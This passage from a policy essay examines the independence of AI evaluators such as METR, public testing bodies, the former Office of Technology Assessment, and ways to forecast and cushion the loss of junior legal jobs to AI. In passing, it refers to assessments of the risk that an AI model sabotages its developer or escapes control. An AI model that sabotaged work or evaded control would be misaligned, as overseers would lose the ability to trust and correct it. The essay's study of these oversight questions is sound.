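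Gyges worries that METR will be too kind to Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's essay also raises the possibility that evaluators will overstate the danger, since he calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank". If he is right, evaluators and their donors may share the industry's exaggerated idea of what AI can do, and a frightening report could please both donors and investors. Cutting every financial tie to Anthropic would not remove this bias.

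METR's record is some evidence against the charge of leniency. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about automated research two weeks before the company sold its shares, about the worst moment for Anthropic. Gyges wrote the essay before that disagreement. But friendships and a shared outlook are more likely to affect which questions people ask than whether they report an awkward number. METR exists to study whether developers will lose control of their AI, a question Anthropic also considers urgent. An assessor from a trade union or a law school might have begun by asking about trainees.

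The network that AI developers and evaluators share can occasionally bring in a useful outside assessor. Tom Cunningham, an economist now on METR's technical staff, reportedly left OpenAI complaining that its research was turning into advocacy. He knows from experience how a company can discourage unwelcome findings, though a critic could count him as another person moving between developers and evaluators.

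The strongest complaints are that METR is too small and lacks legal power. Its website lists about 25 technical staff below its leadership. If all six people at Anthropic come from that group, one company occupies nearly a quarter of it. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't supervise a company with thousands of employees. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators, work for regulators with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. METR is better described as a research team with unusually good access, which makes its reports useful.

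### What would make assessors more independent?

Changing who pays is the easiest reform to design. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would raise about $27 million a quarter, or over $100 million a year. That would support several organisations of METR's size at negligible cost to either company. METR already receives some public money through the AI Security Institute and a contract with the European Union's AI Office. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a company could stop paying after a report it disliked. But it would not help much if developers still picked the evaluator, because an evaluator could still win work with a reputation for leniency.

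Having a regulator assign the assessor would deal with that directly. This worked in Gujarat as part of the package, but there were dozens of interchangeable firms there, and an auditor spent only about three days a year at each factory. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so SecureBio can't take METR's place. An embedded team may also need months to understand how a company works. A regulator could instead assign evaluators within each speciality for, say, two years, and let the developer object only on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest.

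Independent assignment of assessors would become more necessary if outside testing were compulsory, as Amodei proposed in June for the largest models. A developer that has to pass a test has a much stronger reason to look for a lenient tester than one that invites criticism. Such a law therefore depends on someone other than the developer deciding who is qualified and who tests which model.

Until then, rating evaluators could make leniency less attractive. A rating body could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and publish how often the results matched. For matters of judgment, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can recognise overly friendly evaluators. This would raise d in the inequality without a new law. But developers can limit this effect by redacting the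 evidence, and some might use the ratings to find the most lenient evaluator.

The rules on auditors' other business would be easy to copy, and they would affect Accenture most. Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling services based on Claude, or at least keep the two businesses and their pay separate. A total ban on ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because most of them learned their skills at the developers. A narrower rule could ban current commercial partners and shareholders, impose a waiting period on former employees, and require disclosure of close personal relationships.

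The right to disclose redactions places little burden on a developer, and METR already has it. Readers then know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it. A third party could judge that for them. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR appears to have done the same for the cuts to METR's November report. A retired judge with a technical adviser could do it under a confidentiality agreement and restore whatever Anthropic could not justify removing.

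None of these remedies would require a developer to act on what an assessor found. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the audits went to a regulator that could fine them or disconnect their electricity. If an honest report on the office model went to nobody with similar powers, the developer would still decide what to do about it.

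## Which independent bodies could forecast and plan instead?

An independent planning body is an organisation outside the AI industry responsible for forecasting AI's effects and preparing society's response. It would have to combine two kinds of work that different public bodies already do: testing AI models and counting jobs. No existing candidate has the data and powers to combine them.

### Who tests, who forecasts and who plans

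| Body | Main task | Resources | Access to company data | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models | Nearly $90 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models | About $15 million this year | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff | Can demand documents and test models | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market |
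| *International AI Safety Report* | Reviewing research | Over 100 experts, with a British-run secretariat | None by right | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviewing research | 40 experts, with UN support staff | None by right | None |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Measuring and projecting employment | Roughly $700 million a year | None by right | None |

The British institute is the strongest of the testers. It has almost six times the funding of the American center and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the American center. But no law gives the institute access to models, so it depends on companies to invite it, as METR does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, argued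 in 2018 that companies should lead on AI governance, and now also advises the prime minister.

The American center, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. Its official duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, cover voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not employment. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it a poor judge of whether AI needs more rules.

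CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But testing gives it little say in government decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's best models days before the US government took them off the market in June. The results had little influence on the decision, it says, which cabinet members and presidential advisers fought over among themselves. Transformer is sympathetic to a stronger CAISI, which is unsurprising because Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

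The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies with legal power over developers. It can demand documents from developers and test their models, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers have applied only since August 2026, so the Office has a very short record.

Two international expert panels review research on AI but leave forecasting to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers labour markets as well as weapons and loss of control, but its experts make no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to write a yearly report, which is also not meant to prescribe policy. Both panels can tell governments what economists have already published about trainees. If developers and employers keep the relevant records private, the panels will have no research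 based on them to review.

Statistical agencies produce their own evidence. In 2025 economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of paralegals would grow by 1.2% between 2023 and 2033. They assumed that AI would change jobs gradually, as earlier technologies had. The projection may be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it because it specifies an occupation, a number and a date. Most executives' warnings can't be checked this way. However, the projection doesn't distinguish trainees from paralegals with 20 years' experience, and the Bureau can't see what law firms do with their AI models. The developer of the office model can see that work but can't see whom the firms hire.

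Planning gets the least attention. The British government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor effects on jobs and advise on the response. It is the closest thing to a planning body on either side of the Atlantic, but it is part of a government that also wants to attract AI investment, and it can't compel developers to give it anything.

### What the law compels

| Measure | What developers must do | Maximum penalty | Does it reach job loss? |
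|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | Perhaps, as a risk to "society as a whole" |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
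| White House accord | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None | No |

The European penalty is the only one large enough to worry a frontier developer. Anthropic could owe about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales.

The EU's code of practice explains how a developer can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole. The developer of the office model decides whether the disappearance of junior jobs counts as such a risk.

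Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That definition excludes harms such as a hundred thousand graduates each failing to find a first job, which is neither a single incident nor property damage. New York's law is modelled on California's and has the same gap, although it also creates a state office to oversee the largest developers.

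The federal government has tried to replace state AI rules without settling on rules of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so those laws stand until a court or Congress overturns them.

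*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would have displaced some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also contains whistleblower protections and a system of independent audits. Developers would have to use auditors licensed by CAISI but could ignore their recommendations. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the limits on states too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its likely failure matters for the office model's trainees because the draft also had provisions for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

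Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The lawmakers' summary, as reported there, doesn't mention jobs, probably because legislators who want to pass a bill quickly find it easier to agree about catastrophic risk than about employment.

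Trump's main order on testing, signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to Fortune (2026). He had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The order tells agencies to create a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Secrecy makes sense for cyberattacks, but people couldn't use classified forecasts to plan for changes in the job market.

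The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and by OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. No regulator enforces the accord. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were rewarded with permission to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

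The signatories didn't agree on who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a developer's controls and then be hired to review them, or could accept an assignment too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. Gujarat's old system had much more detailed rules than the accord does.

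### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office that studied the effects of new technology in advance, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972 because members had to rely on the executive branch and industry for technical advice, and both often had an interest in promoting the technology. OTA's staff studied what a technology might do to the country and what Congress could do about it, but they never tested products for approval.

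A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Most topics came from committee chairs, who could also make requests on behalf of their committee's senior minority member. The board and the director could propose studies too. Neither companies nor the president could choose the topics. There were always more requests than the staff could handle, so a topic that interested several committees and both parties had the best chance of being studied.

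For each study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled an advisory panel of people who disagreed, such as executives, union officials, academics and campaigners. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts but did not write the report or have to endorse it, so OTA could use the industry's knowledge without giving the industry a veto. More outside experts then reviewed the text. The reports set out several options for Congress, with the likely effects of each, but recommended none, so members of either party could use them.

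In 1984 the Defense Department tested the independence of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by asking it to withdraw a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter. Carter had concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy, which undercut the case for one of President Reagan's favourite projects. OTA sent the paper to outside reviewers and kept it in print.

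The office also studied problems very close to the trainees'. *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) examined how computers would affect clerical jobs up to 2000. *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986) covered how to help displaced adults find new work. With about 200 people, the office was forecasting the effects of office automation and laying out possible responses when personal computers were still new to most workplaces.

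The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous autumn and wanted to cut Congress's own budget before cutting others. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics argued that other agencies could do its work and that its reports, which often took 18 months or more, arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. Some conservatives also thought it leaned towards the Democrats. The House voted to keep part of it, but the final budget had no money for it.

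The critics had a point about speed, though a long report on the future of clerical work doesn't go out of date in 18 months. The closure also shows that careful, balanced work doesn't protect an office if its funders can do without it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act and could revive OTA by funding it. OTA's last budget would be over $45 million in today's money, about three times what CAISI has this year. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a larger team for technology assessment, but nobody has assigned it to forecast junior employment.

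The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created two years after OTA, has survived because committees need its estimate of what a bill will cost before the bill can go forward. CBO sometimes supplies these estimates within days. It makes no recommendations either, and it publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened. CBO has a legal right to data from federal agencies, but not to the records of AI companies. A planning body would be harder to abolish if some routine decision, such as the yearly budget for training grants, depended on its forecast.

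The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model for international panels on AI. Scientists volunteer to assess published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings later. But a full round takes five to seven years, and seven years ago no chatbot could have reviewed a contract. The climate panel can also rely on thousands of openly published studies because no company controls the temperature records.

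### Political pressure, capture and mistakes

CAISI's recent history shows how easily politicians can interfere with a public body. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter that open findings help the whole research community (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). After the reported halt, NIST posted news of a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model, so the ban either ended or allowed findings about a rival country.

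Agencies that count jobs are vulnerable too. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak employment figures. Legislators also influence what agencies study. When a House committee considered a bill on measuring the energy and water that data centres use, Representative Luz Rivas wanted to amend it to cover the effects on nearby communities. According to Roll Call, she said the majority threatened to drop the whole bill if she offered the amendment.

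A company can also choose not to study something, and nobody outside will hear about it. Budd's letter and Rivas's complaint are public, which gives voters some chance to object. A planning body would be safer inside the legislative branch, where a president can't dismiss its director so easily. A fixed term for the director and publication dates set years ahead would add to its independence. It would still need protection from Congress, and several years of guaranteed funding would help.

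Industry capture is a bigger danger for testing than for planning. A testing institute has to recruit many of its experts from the developers. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it for that reason. IFP, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, suggests a foundation to pay for recruitment and industry partnerships. That could bring in money faster than Congress will, but it might also make CAISI depend on the companies it tests. Labour economists have plenty of employers outside AI, so a body that studied trainees could more easily hire people with no stake in its findings.

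The developers' strongest objection is that public bodies don't know enough, which is true today mainly because the law doesn't give them the access they need. The bill that would make CAISI permanent keeps its agreements with developers voluntary (House Science Committee, 2026), and Roll Call reports that it would authorise only $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million before withdrawing the amendment. The EU has shown that a legislature can require access. Congress is slow, but that matters less once a standing agency exists, because it can publish monthly figures without a new law.

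Independent forecasters can also make large mistakes. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected about 21 million people to buy health insurance through the new government marketplaces in 2016, and roughly 10 million did. It had to predict how employers and families would respond to something new, and predicting what law firms will do with AI is hard for the same reason. Outside forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than company leaders have. An independent body therefore can't promise better forecasts than a developer's, but it can publish its errors, since it has no product to sell, and prepare responses that don't depend on the forecast being right.

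### Money spent on the rules

Companies have much more money for influencing AI rules than public bodies have for studying AI. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, though not all of it on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million in 2024.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national rules over separate state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta committed $65 million to its own groups for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These figures date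 from before most of the midterm campaign, so the final totals are probably higher.

Anthropic's single donation was larger than CAISI's funding for the year, and Leading the Future raised more than twelve times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. Anthropic's money may well support better laws than Brockman's does, but both donors have a stake in AI and are helping to choose the legislators who will decide how closely anyone examines it. A planning body that needed a new budget every year would depend on those legislators for its funding.

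### Planning for the loss of junior jobs

If Congress asked an independent body to prepare for the possibility that law firms stop hiring trainees because of the office model, the body would first need records that no one now keeps in one place.

American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, for unemployment insurance. Most states don't ask for job titles, though Alaska does. If every state asked for them, and the Census Bureau added workers' ages from its own files, economists could count newly hired junior lawyers and paralegals within about six months. The body would also need developers to report each month how many tasks customers in each industry delegate to AI, and how many of those they delegate entirely, but it wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations.

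Employers' explanations would be less useful. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that file mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause, and for most of the first year none of the roughly 160 companies that filed said yes. A company that cancels next year's hiring files no notice. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would address part of this gap by requiring large companies to report jobs they leave unfilled because of AI, but it would still rely on companies' accounts of their own motives.

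A developer could refuse to share its counts, or stop sharing them when they became embarrassing, so the body would need legal authority to demand them. Federal statistical law offers a model for protecting the counts. It bars agencies from using confidential records for anything but statistics, and an employee who leaks them can go to prison. The same protection would address developers' fear for their trade secrets and weaken the lawyers' argument against looking for bad news, because plaintiffs couldn't use the body's records as evidence.

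The body could then publish a forecast every six months, with a probability and a deadline. It might give a 35% chance that law firms will hire at least 10% fewer juniors next year if Congress does nothing, and a 20% chance if Congress subsidises juniors' pay. Developers could answer the same questions. Everyone's accuracy scores would be public, so the office model's developer could easily show that it knows more than outsiders, if it does.

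Congress would still have to act on the forecast, and it might take years. It can avoid that delay by deciding in advance what will happen when a statistic reaches a certain level. Unemployment insurance already works this way. Workers in a state can get extra weeks of benefits, without a new law, when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years.

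A trigger for junior jobs has to balance false alarms against missed ones. Suppose the body compares junior hiring in exposed occupations with hiring elsewhere each quarter, and its estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. To avoid reacting to a single odd number, it waits for two bad quarters in a row. If the errors in different quarters are independent, these are the odds:

| Measured fall needed in both quarters | Chance of a false alarm within five years if nothing has changed | Chance of catching a real 15% fall in its first two quarters |
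|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 99% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 80% |
| 15% | Almost zero | 25% |

Cheap measures should start at 5%, because a false alarm would do little damage. The body could warn law schools and applicants, and survey firms about their plans. Expensive measures could wait for 10%. In payroll data for young American workers, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs had already reached 15% by mid-2025. That figure measures employment, not hiring, but a 10% trigger tied to it would have been reached while economists were still arguing about the cause. The measures should therefore help graduates even if high interest rates turn out to be to blame.

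A subsidy for trainees is one such measure. Suppose it costs a law firm $30,000 a year more to employ a trainee than to have the office model do her work, and that a year's training adds $50,000 to the value of her later work. The firm can expect only $20,000 of that, because she may leave and some of the benefit goes to her and her clients. It would lose $10,000 by hiring her, so it doesn't hire her, even though society would gain $20,000. A subsidy of slightly more than $10,000 would change the firm's decision. Subsidizing 50,000 trainees, including those whom firms would have hired anyway, would cost about $500 million a year. The 3% tax that Amodei once suggested would raise that much from Anthropic alone in one quarter.

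This result assumes the training is worth $50,000. If the next version of the office model can also do a senior lawyer's work, the training may be worth only $20,000, and the subsidy would pay people to prepare for jobs that won't exist. The body should then spend the money on wage insurance or training for other careers instead. To choose, it would have to forecast the demand for experienced lawyers ten years ahead, and the developer's test results and the hiring records aren't enough to do that. Congress could make the subsidy expire after two years unless the body published a new estimate showing that the training was still worth its cost.
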